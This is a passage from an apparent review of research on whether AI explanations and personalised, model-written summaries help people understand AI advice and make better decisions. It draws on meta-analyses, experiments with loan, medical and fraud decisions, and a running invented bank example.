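*RELAY*, by Chan and colleagues, tested whether tailoring summaries to the reader introduces false or unsupported claims, or bias against particular groups. Five language models wrote summaries with and without information about the reader, and GPT-5.2 checked them for both problems. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2's own summaries.

| Information in the prompt | Reader's questions covered | Claims that the source supports | Added explanations that medical literature supports |
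|---|---|---|---|
| None about the reader | 42.5% | 97.6% | 64.2% |
| Profile as a list | 56.4% | 95.2% | 50.9% |
| Profile as a life story | 55.7% | 92.3% | 48.8% |
| Same reader's needs on an earlier topic | 53.3% | 94.7% | 53.0% |

When given a profile, the model covered more of what readers had asked about, but more of its claims lacked support. When given the life story, the share of unsupported claims about the source rose from 2.4% to 7.7%. The last column covers material the model added to help the reader, such as definitions. Its figures may overstate the problem, because the check used only five short excerpts from the medical literature for each claim, and a true statement could easily be missing from them.

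Biased wording was rare. It appeared only in summaries by the smaller models, mostly when the profile was a life story. The highest rate was 6.5%, for Qwen3-4B, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o produced none. A profile written as a list of facts therefore seems safer than a story, and summaries based on one covered readers' questions about as well.

These summaries were not the ones people read in the comprehension test, so the study does not show that any one text both taught people more and contained more errors. There is a hint of this in the individual results, where five people did clearly worse with the personalised summaries and some of their conversations with the chatbot had drifted into speculation or away from the main findings.

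### Simple summaries that knowledgeable readers skip

If a language model can't reliably write at a given level of complexity, a designer might prefer to give everyone the simplest version. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of doing so in three earlier experiments, with 199, 191 and 203 people. Each person read summaries of three research papers, each at a different level of complexity. Experts wrote the summaries in the first experiment, and language models wrote them in the other two.

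People who knew little about a topic generally had the best reading experience with the simplest summary. Those who knew more found the three levels about equally engaging. However, readers had to open each section of a summary, and the more knowledgeable readers skipped more sections of the simple versions, most often the one on the study's limitations. This skipping is a reason not to conclude from the ratings alone that the simplest version suits everyone.

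In the first two experiments, the simple summaries also contained less information. In the third, the language model had to explain difficult details instead of leaving them out, and knowledgeable readers still skipped more.

By skipping text, these readers missed something they could not already have known, although cognitive load theory treats skipping as fairly harmless for experts. General knowledge of a topic does not include the weaknesses of a particular study. Similarly, a loan officer reading a chatty page about an applicant might stop at the second sentence, about why debt matters, and miss a later warning that the system has little data on applicants with eleven years in the same job. A warning like that belongs at the top, at least in the version for experienced readers.

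### Longer answers under time pressure

Li and colleagues tested their assistant on 13 users of the software: five novices, four intermediates and four experts. Each user had ten minutes to answer eight certification exam questions with the ordinary assistant, and ten minutes to answer another eight with the version that adjusted to their expertise.

On five-point scales, people rated the adjusted version higher for helpfulness (3.08 compared with 2.84) but lower for ease of understanding (3.46 compared with 3.61). With 13 participants, those gaps are totals of only three points and two points, so one or two people answering differently could have reversed either. The exam results are just as uncertain. On questions where they consulted the assistant, novices averaged 56.0% with the adjusted version and 49.2% with the ordinary one, and experts averaged 74.2% and 68.3%. Intermediates did worse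 with the adjusted version (51.3% compared with 56.3%).

A follow-up suggests that time pressure may have lowered the ratings for ease of understanding. Four of the novices later compared pairs of answers to their own queries without a time limit, and found the adjusted answer easier to understand in 86% of the comparisons. The answers for novices were long, with examples and step-by-step directions, and took longer to appear, which is a drawback when time is limited. A new analyst might therefore rate the same explanation as confusing when he has a queue of loan files and as clear when he has time to read it, even if his knowledge hasn't changed.

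Li and colleagues judged people's expertise by their self-reported roles and experience. Judging it by their questions would have been misleading, because novices tended to copy the exam's wording and so sounded like experts.

### A lesson that language models rated highly

In the experiments so far, readers had a text in front of them or had just finished it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations written by language models can teach a skill in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. Several of the researchers had worked on the Island Game, which used explanation templates handwritten by experts, and they wanted to know whether language models could write the explanations instead.

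The skill was finding a fault efficiently. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one broken part and chose which point to test first. The best test splits the possible faults into two equal groups, so that either result rules out half of them. If a share p of the possible faults falls into the smaller group, the expected amount of information from the test, in bits, is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

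With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, and a test that separates one fault from the other seven yields about 0.54 bits. The score for each answer depended on how much information the test yielded, and the best available test scored 1. After training on circuits, people also tried the same strategy on blocked water pipes and on finding a number in an ordered list.

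A learning program first worked out the strategy as a set of logical rules. Language models then translated the rules into plain English explanations, and other language models scored these for qualities such as helpfulness, depth and level of detail. The researchers picked the final texts from the top-scoring quarter. The scoring models also rated texts produced this way higher than the hand-written templates from the Island Game and the fruit-sorting experiment.

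Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also got the machine-written explanations and 42 got short ones written by an expert. In the main tests, which the researchers had specified in advance, the groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The high scores from the language models did not predict a benefit to people.

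Ai and colleagues then divided people by how well they had done on their first attempt. Among the 56 who started well, those given the short expert-written explanations did 1.08 standard deviations better on circuits than those who had only practised, and 0.97 better than those given the machine-written ones. These stronger learners did no better with the machine-written explanations than with practice alone. The researchers suggest that the machine-written texts were too long for the task, while the expert's stated the rule for choosing a test directly.

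This seems to conflict with the expertise reversal effect, because the stronger learners were the ones who gained, but the two can be reconciled. Beginners may not know enough to use a brief hint, as research on learning from text and pictures has found, and a two-line rule is not the kind of extensive guidance that burdens experts. A good first attempt may also reflect quick thinking or luck rather than knowledge of circuits.

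The result may simply not hold up in further studies. The researchers divided participants this way only after their main tests had found nothing, and the groups averaged fewer than 20 people. Short explanations are worth testing again on stronger learners, but this result is not yet enough to cast doubt on a pattern supported by 60 teaching studies.

### Captions for explanation charts

Language models can also explain the charts that AI systems use to explain their output. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people looked at seven charts of this kind, such as a feature attribution for a patient's risk of death and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. They saw each chart once on its own and once with a caption in which GPT-5.6 Sol explained what the AI was for, how to read the chart and what it showed in this case, and added an analogy.

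With the captions, people rated their understanding of how the model worked 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust in its prediction 0.26 points higher. Both ratings rose for all seven charts. The gains were larger for people who seldom used tools for explaining AI, as one would expect if the captions supplied missing AI knowledge. Frequent users had also rated the charts higher to begin with, so they had less room to improve.

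The study did not test comprehension, and there are two reasons to interpret the ratings cautiously. The captions added six short paragraphs, but people spent only about 5% longer on the pages that had them, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have read the caption instead of the chart, or skimmed both. The prompt also told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any improvements in accuracy from the original studies, and the caption for the circuit board reported that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading that could make someone trust the prediction more without understanding the heat map.

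Everyone got the same caption for a given chart, and the prompt listed non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers together as its audience. The study therefore shows that people like having a caption, but not that a caption for a particular reader would work better than a general one. Even a general caption could be useful to the loan officer if it explained what −16 is measured from, and one question would be enough to check whether it did.

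### Whether the text is faithful

An explanation can suit its reader well and still misdescribe the AI system. Truss and colleagues note that when a language model puts a chart into words, the chart may misrepresent the system and the text may misrepresent the chart.

The bank could catch many errors of the second kind by calculation. If the text said that debts counted most against the applicant, a program could compare this with the chart, where income took off more points. If it said that she would be approved once she cleared her debts, the program could rerun the scoring rule without the debts and get a score of 47, which is still too low for approval.

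The analyst's sentence about debt said that repayments leave little to spare if her income falls. The system subtracts a point for every £1,000 of debt, and nothing in it represents repayments or a fall in income. The sentence is sensible advice about lending that the analyst needs, but it does not give the system's reason, and calculation would not reveal this problem. The more a language model adds to help a newcomer, the more of the text describes the world rather than the system, and newcomers are the least able to tell the two apart. The text should therefore separate them, for instance by putting what the system calculated in one paragraph and background about lending in another.

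Asking a second language model to check the text is not enough. In the teaching study by Ai and colleagues, several explanations that language models scored highly left out the structure of the circuit, which was a critical mistake. The researchers noticed because they knew the subject and could check the text against the rules.

The problem is harder when the language model itself gives the advice. There may be no chart or scoring rule behind the text, and if the officer asks why the model recommended refusal, its answer is more generated text. That answer can be clear, plausible and well suited to her without reporting what produced the recommendation. In the skin disease experiment, fluent text of this kind led lay people to accept wrong diagnoses.

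The officer can still test such an explanation by changing the facts. If the stated reason for recommending refusal is the applicant's income, she can submit the same file with an income of £60,000. If the model still recommends refusal, income was at best part of the reason. If she then changes only the postcode and the model recommends approval, she has learned that the postcode affected the recommendation, which the explanation did not mention.

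## Whether explanations improve decisions

Suppose the bank randomly divides its loan officers into three groups and gives them all the same 100 past applications. Officers working alone get 60 right on average, those who also see the system's advice get 68, and those who see the advice with the bar chart get 69. Advice with the chart therefore adds nine correct decisions, eight from the advice and one from the chart. A study that compared only the first and third groups would find the gain of nine but couldn't show how much of it came from the chart.

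To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare advice that includes an explanation with the same advice without one. Comparing explained advice with no help shows a larger benefit, but that benefit mostly reflects how good the advice is.

### Most of the gain comes from the advice

Haag made both comparisons in the 2026 meta-analysis, which pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. In every experiment, people saw the explanation while making a decision that could be right or wrong, such as whether a borrower would repay or a mushroom was edible.

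People who got AI advice with an explanation did better than people without help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who got unexplained AI advice by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained advice did better than about 70% of people without help and about 54% of people with unexplained advice.

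The number of extra correct decisions this gain represents depends on how much accuracy varies between people. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), one of the pooled articles, found that individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With that spread, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is about one extra correct decision in 100.

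### Larger gains in weaker studies

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers problems such as missing data and selective reporting. Seventeen experiments had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. A major concern was that researchers had not said how they assigned people to groups, or had not checked that the groups were similar at the start. If more careful people end up in the group with explanations, that group will do better whatever the explanations contain.

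Adding explanations to AI advice raised performance by 0.05 standard deviations in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (−0.01 to 0.15).

Gains of 0.09 and 0.07 are practically the same, so the loss of significance matters less than the upper end of the interval. Even a gain of 0.15 would mean fewer than two extra correct decisions in 100, given the spread Alufaisan and colleagues found. The pooled evidence therefore makes a large average benefit unlikely, at least for the kinds of explanation and task that researchers have tested.

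The link between bias and larger gains is less certain, because only four studies were at high risk of bias and they may have had something else in common, such as tasks that suit explanations. The pattern also didn't hold in the comparison with no help, where low-risk studies found a larger gain (0.62) than studies with some concerns (0.37), although that difference could be due to chance.

### How much the results vary

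An average can hide large differences between experiments. Meta-analysts measure these differences with I², the percentage of the variation in results that isn't explained by chance differences in who took part. It was 86% in the comparison with no help and 50% in the one with AI advice alone.

Haag then removed the five results that fitted the second comparison worst. The average gain barely changed, at 0.10, but I² fell to 15%. Haag concludes that a few unusual experiments caused most of the variation. That may be right, but removing the results that differ most will always make the rest look more alike.

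The results of the individual experiments Haag summarises differ. Explanations substantially improved performance when people had to tell which city a street photograph came from. They also helped visitors to an art festival decide whether mushrooms were safe to eat. But in an investment game, people who saw why an AI expected a borrower to repay sometimes followed wrong predictions and did worse than people who saw only the prediction. In a study of toxic comments, people with AI help did slightly worse than people without it, whether or not the help included explanations.

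The style of explanation does not account for these differences. Compared with AI advice alone, the average gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the gain for feature attributions was statistically significant, but a direct test found no reliable difference between the three styles (p = 0.49). The true effect of counterfactuals could be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.21, and in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people made better decisions with counterfactuals than with feature attributions.

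### Other meta-analyses

An earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), reached much the same conclusion. It found that explainable AI improved people's performance, but no more than AI predictions alone did. According to Haag, it covered only nine articles, and its estimate of the gain over AI predictions was about as small as the newer one.

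Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested for complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI working together do better than either does alone. Across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, but better than the person alone by 0.64. Neither result depended significantly on whether the AI gave an explanation.

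This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's because it compares different experiments. If researchers tend to add explanations when the task is hard, systems with explanations would seem to do badly even if the explanations helped.

The same problem affects the newest result, which seems to contradict the others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. As before, a person working with AI outperformed the person alone (by 0.53) but not the better of the two working alone (−0.35). This time, gains over the person alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

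That could mean explanations from generative AI are more useful than earlier kinds. But the gain is relative to people working without help, so it combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. Systems that gave explanations may also have given better advice or been used for different tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and did not correct for the number of characteristics they examined. The agents' reliability is also uncertain, because humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

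| Meta-analysis | Evidence | What it compared | Result for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 articles | Explained advice with AI advice alone | No effect |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments | Gains in experiments with and without explanations | No significant difference |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 articles | Explained advice with AI advice alone | Gain of 0.09, or 0.07 without high-risk studies |
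| Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2026 | 420 papers on generative AI | Gains in experiments with and without explanations | Larger gains over people alone |

### When the person and the AI are equally good

An explanation is most likely to produce complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, when the two are about equally accurate, because each can then correct many of the other's mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier experiments had rarely met this condition. In the studies they reviewed, explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone was still more accurate than people working with its help.

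They therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. In two of the three tasks, people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative. In the third, they answered reasoning questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% of the time on the reasoning questions.

Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw one of several explanations. For the reviews, the simplest explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, and another also highlighted the words that counted against it. For the law questions, the explanations were short written arguments based on a test preparation book. Each group had around 100 people. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not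 do by copying the AI.

On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but none of the explanations significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88% of the time.

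The overall figures combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but it made them less accurate on beer reviews and law questions when the AI was wrong. An AI that is right 84% of the time gives about five correct answers for each wrong one, so a loss of about five percentage points in people's accuracy when the AI is wrong cancels a one-point gain when it is right.

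Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants had learned to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, people saw only the reasons for its answer, and when it was unsure, they also saw the reasons against it. This made people less inclined to agree with the AI when it was unsure, as intended, but did not significantly improve their decisions, perhaps because people who doubted a wrong answer could not always find the right one.

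More people found the AI useful when it came with adaptive explanations written by an expert than when it showed only its confidence: 70% versus 57% for beer reviews, 65% versus 49% for book reviews, and 63% versus 45% for law questions. A bank that chose between the two systems by asking its staff would therefore pick the explanations, even though they did not improve accuracy over showing confidence alone.

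### When people ignore good advice

Alufaisan and colleagues compared the three conditions from the loan example at the start of this section. Half of their 300 participants judged whether people in American census data had high incomes, and half judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Within each half, 50 people had no help, 50 saw only an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an if-then rule that explained it. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

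When predicting incomes, where the AI was right 84% of the time, people did better with its help than without it. Adding the rules to its predictions made no significant difference (p = 0.28). When predicting reoffending, where the AI was right only 69% of the time, the three groups did not differ significantly. The rules also didn't make people more likely to follow the AI or better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones.

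Nearly all of the 200 people with AI help would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. Only 14 beat it, and ten of those 14 saw its predictions without explanations. When asked how they had decided, 80 people cited the facts of the case without mentioning the AI, and only 16 said they mainly followed it.

The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but not one of 0.09. An experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. With 50 or 100 per group, an experiment will usually find no significant difference, whether or not the effect is real. The pooled estimate is therefore more informative than a count of the experiments that found a significant benefit.

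### Experiments with professionals

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar work for a small payment, so the results may not apply to people who make such decisions professionally. The clearest positive result comes from a study of professionals, *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (2024), in which Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had 48 factory workers inspect images of electronic products for defects and 113 radiologists examine chest X-rays. All of them saw the AI's assessment, and some also saw a heat map of the areas that had led to it.

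The heat maps raised performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 points among the radiologists, compared with the same AI without them. Both gains are much larger than the pooled average. A heat map shows an inspector where to look, and someone who knows what a faulty part looks like can then check the part directly. The result may not extend to lending, because a loan officer cannot check whether an applicant will repay, however clearly a chart shows the system's reasons.

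Clinicians benefited less in the experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate, while others were deliberately biased, for example by diagnosing heart failure in anyone with a high body mass index.

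| Help | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 |

Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI help. The explanations were heat maps, and those for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned clinicians that the advice was unreliable. But showing the heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 percentage points of accuracy lost to biased advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Biased advice lowered accuracy far more than good advice raised it, and the explanations changed neither effect much.

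In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two ways of explaining AI advice to 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One marked the relevant area of the X-ray, and the other showed similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with the marked areas and 85.3% with the earlier images. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively.

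By these figures, marking the X-ray is the better format if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. But every participant got an explanation with the advice, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better than no explanation. Physicians also accepted wrong advice three times in four, so they weren't checking it very effectively.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the exact method of calculating a feature attribution matters in fraud detection. The study compared eight versions of Shapley values, which give each input a share of the score by averaging its effect over all combinations of the other inputs. The versions differ in the baseline they compare an input's value with to calculate its effect.

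This choice can greatly change an explanation. The invented bank's chart compares the applicant with a typical one, so her income takes off 16 points. If the chart instead compared her with someone who had no income, debts, missed payments or years in the job, it would start at 11 points. Her income would add 30 and her employment 11, while her debts would take off 12 and her missed payment 5. Both charts are faithful and total 35 points, but the second shows her income as her main strength instead of her main weakness.

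The study's 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with each version and with no explanation. No version improved their performance, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Common technical measures of a good explanation, including a measure of faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people found clear or useful.

Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software, so they had no obvious interest in finding that explanations don't help. If the reviews were spread evenly, each version had only about 400, so a small effect on accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The increase in confidence could still affect how people work. A loan officer who is unsure about a file may ask a colleague, which is a useful check, and she is less likely to do so if a chart makes her feel sure without making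 her more accurate.

### Opposite effects in one experiment

An explanation with little overall effect may still have two strong effects that offset each other. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to separate these effects in a 2026 experiment, reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. Two hundred people classified prices with help from an AI, and some also saw which features had influenced its recommendation.

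The researchers looked at how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI. They call such a change a negative consultation, and loan 9 in the earlier table of ten loans is an example. Loans 4 and 5, where the person switched from a wrong answer to a right one, would be positive consultations.

After controlling for other attitudes, people who found the system more transparent had fewer negative consultations. But they also trusted the AI's competence more and attributed more responsibility to it, and both attitudes were associated with more negative consultations. Perceived transparency therefore seemed to protect people from bad advice directly, but also to make them more willing to accept it through these two attitudes. The researchers found no comparable effects on positive consultations.

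Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but they only measured, and did not vary, how transparent, competent and responsible people thought the AI was. Inattention, for example, might make people both more trusting and more prone to mistakes. The experiment therefore suggests that explanations could cause mistakes through trust and a shift in responsibility, but does not establish that they do.

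### When the AI is better than its user

Much of the research on explanations assumes that people can catch enough of the AI's mistakes to matter. That becomes less likely the more the AI outperforms them. The table shows accuracy in four experiments. The first is from a study that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe the second (hotels) and the fourth (birds).

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
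|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether income is high | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel and bird experiments are especially informative because they used the same design and pool of participants, and an AI of the same accuracy. People improved on the AI's results when identifying birds but made them worse when spotting fake reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis found this pattern across the experiments. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

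The meta-analysis proposes that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Knowledge of the subject would then help with both the task and that judgment, though the meta-analysis did not test this idea directly.

The gap between AI and physicians is now very wide in some kinds of medical diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

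If one of these physicians and the system make their mistakes independently, then in 100 very hard cases only the system will be right in about 53 (0.83 × 0.64) and only the physician in about six (0.17 × 0.36). To be more accurate than the system when working with it, she has to overrule it in more of the six cases than of the 53. In practice there would probably be fewer than six, because a case that is hard for the system is likely to be hard for her too.

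A persuasive explanation would make this physician more accurate simply because she would overrule the system less often. So when the AI is this much more accurate than the person, better decisions with explanations than with advice alone are weak evidence that the explanations helped people judge the advice, unless researchers report results separately for right and wrong advice, as Bansal and colleagues did.

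To do better than the system alone, the physician would need an explanation that helps her spot its few mistakes without making her doubt its many correct answers. None of the experiments above found an explanation that reliably does this when the AI is much more accurate than the person using it.

Average accuracy is not always the right measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that rare errors can be extremely harmful in areas such as radiology and bail decisions. Suppose a physician wrongly overrules an AI system three times, each time leading only to an extra blood test, but once stops it from missing a fatal infection. The pair would be less accurate than the system alone, but most patients would still prefer the pair. An explanation that helped her catch that one error could be worth having even if it lowered her average accuracy, but researchers who counted every mistake equally would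 record it as a failure.

### Explanations matched to prior knowledge

The pooled results provide little evidence about tailoring because the experiments behind them hardly tested it. Haag summarises all 27 articles and describes none that matched explanations to what the reader already knew. The adaptive explanations of Bansal and colleagues come closest, but they adapted to the AI's confidence and were the same for every reader.

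A few of the articles did look at knowledge or experience. In one of the mushroom studies, neither people's knowledge of the subject nor a lesson beforehand significantly affected how well they did. Another article tested explanations for diagnosing neurological disorders, separately with the general public and with medical participants. Participants with more experience seemed to make worse decisions, and the researchers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. Haag also wanted to test whether people's knowledge of AI changed the effect of explanations, but most studies had not reported that knowledge.

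The gain of 0.09 is therefore an average for explanations that were not tailored to the reader. Explanations may do almost nothing for anyone, or they may help some people and hinder others. For example, if they raised novices' performance by 0.29 standard deviations and lowered experts' by 0.11, the average gain in an experiment with equal numbers of each would be 0.09. Giving explanations only to the novices would raise the average to about 0.15, which is still small.

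In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers should put less effort into explanations and more into dividing work between people and AI. Their 2026 analysis supports more work on dividing tasks, since pairs that split a task into separate parts tended to do better, though that comparison is also between different experiments. The evidence also supports putting less effort into explanations that are the same for everyone. It does not show whether tailored explanations would do better. Testing that requires an experiment in which people with different levels of knowledge get advice alone, advice with a standard explanation, or advice with an explanation matched to what they know.

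## When understanding an explanation changes a decision

The pooled experiments show that explanations add little to AI advice on average. For an explanation to improve a decision, the person has to read it, find something in it that they were not already using, and use that to tell good advice from bad. People can fail at any of these steps, and the pooled results don't show at which step the benefit is lost.

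### How closely people read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that many participants hardly read the explanations, though the researchers had assumed they would. Participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would finish their degrees or drop out. For each of 15 students, they saw the student's grades, finances and family background, made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

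The analysis covered 283 people. Some saw only the suggestion, while the rest also saw how much each fact had counted, shown as highlighting in the student's data table, as a bar chart or as text. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this step. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people tested this way missed it, although they had passed an ordinary attention check.

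These people's accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, and quick final choices were at least as accurate as slow ones, so they were not clicking at random. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice. Throughout the experiment, people spent about half as long on the suggestion when it matched their first choice as when it didn't.

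That is a reasonable way to save time, but it means people rarely look for mistakes they share with the AI. At the invented bank, an officer who already intends to refuse an applicant has little reason to read why the system also recommends refusal, even if both opinions rest on the same clerical error.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. The three formats contained the same kind of information, but only the text and the bar chart reliably made people more likely to switch. Text had the strongest effect on people who reported no experience with AI. They switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them judge the advice. People with AI experience switched 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was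 wrong.

AI experience did not always protect people, since bar charts misled experienced people 59.0% of the time. The overall gap between 48% and 34% was statistically significant, but Spillner and colleagues did not test how it varied with format and AI experience. Their main analysis found that AI experience weakened the effect of text on switching, but it combined good and bad advice. Experienced people may therefore judge explanations better, or they may just be more reluctant to change their minds.

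### What is left for an explanation to add

Even a careful reader gains nothing from an explanation that repeats what she has already taken into account. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a method for estimating how much an explanation could still add. The method requires past cases with known outcomes, a list of possible actions and a score for each result, such as one point for a correct decision.

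The benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of facts occurs with each outcome and always takes the action with the best expected score. Nobody with the same information can do better on average. The table uses the example of the bank's 100 past applications again, with invented figures.

| Who decides | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker who knows only that 55 of the 100 borrowers repaid | 55 |
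| Ideal decision-maker who also sees every file | 80 |
| Officers with the system's advice | 68 |
| Officers with the advice and the bar chart | 69 |

Guo and colleagues define three values, which here are:

- theoretical value: 80 − 55 = 25 decisions
- human-complementary value: 80 − 68 = 12 decisions
- behavioural value: 69 − 68 = 1 decision

The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain by using the files well. It doesn't depend on the explanation, which the researchers consider an advantage. If using the files well hardly improved on the 55 right decisions that come from approving everyone, there would be little point in designing an explanation of the files.

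The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that the officers' decisions do not already capture. The example assumes that the ideal decision-maker can do no better with the officers' decisions than copy them. The behavioural value is what an experiment measures when it adds the explanation. The chart has therefore produced one of the 12 extra decisions available.

Suppose an ideal decision-maker who saw the officers' decisions and the charts, but not the files, would get 70 right. The information in the charts would then account for two of the 12 decisions. The other ten would depend on facts in the files that the officers had overlooked, and a chart could help with those only by showing the officers where to look.

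An explanation calculated from the file and the advice does not help an ideal decision-maker, who has already drawn every conclusion the file supports. Offering people an explanation therefore assumes that they miss something. A novice usually misses more than an expert, so an explanation can add more. But the expert may be better at acting on a hint about where to look, for the reasons Chen and colleagues give about intuitions.

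Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the information available in the reviews, which left much room for improvement. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11).

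However, highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is fake, so most of the benefit may have had nothing to do with understanding. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists this experiment among those in which the AI was much more accurate than people. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have improved their results, even if it only looked like an explanation.

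The other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used beer and book reviews. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Nearly all of them contained almost no useful information that was not already reflected in people's own decisions, so Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure. But they already knew the results, and a prediction made before an experiment would be more convincing.

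They suggest having a few people do the task without explanations first, then choosing the explanation that adds most to what those people already use. This would fit explanations to a group's prior knowledge without a quiz, but the bank couldn't use it to work out what each officer needs.

### When checking is worth the effort

Someone who has found something useful in an explanation still has to decide whether to check the advice or just accept it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously. On this view, explanations often fail because studying them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone.

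They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line showing the route. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and, in an unplanned analysis, also raised accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same route but were tedious to follow. They led to more overreliance than the line did and were no better than giving the answer alone.

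When the line turned blue after passing through a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. People also overrelied less when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last experiment, people could give up some of their pay to have an explanation. They gave up more for drawn routes than for written ones, and more in medium mazes than in small ones.

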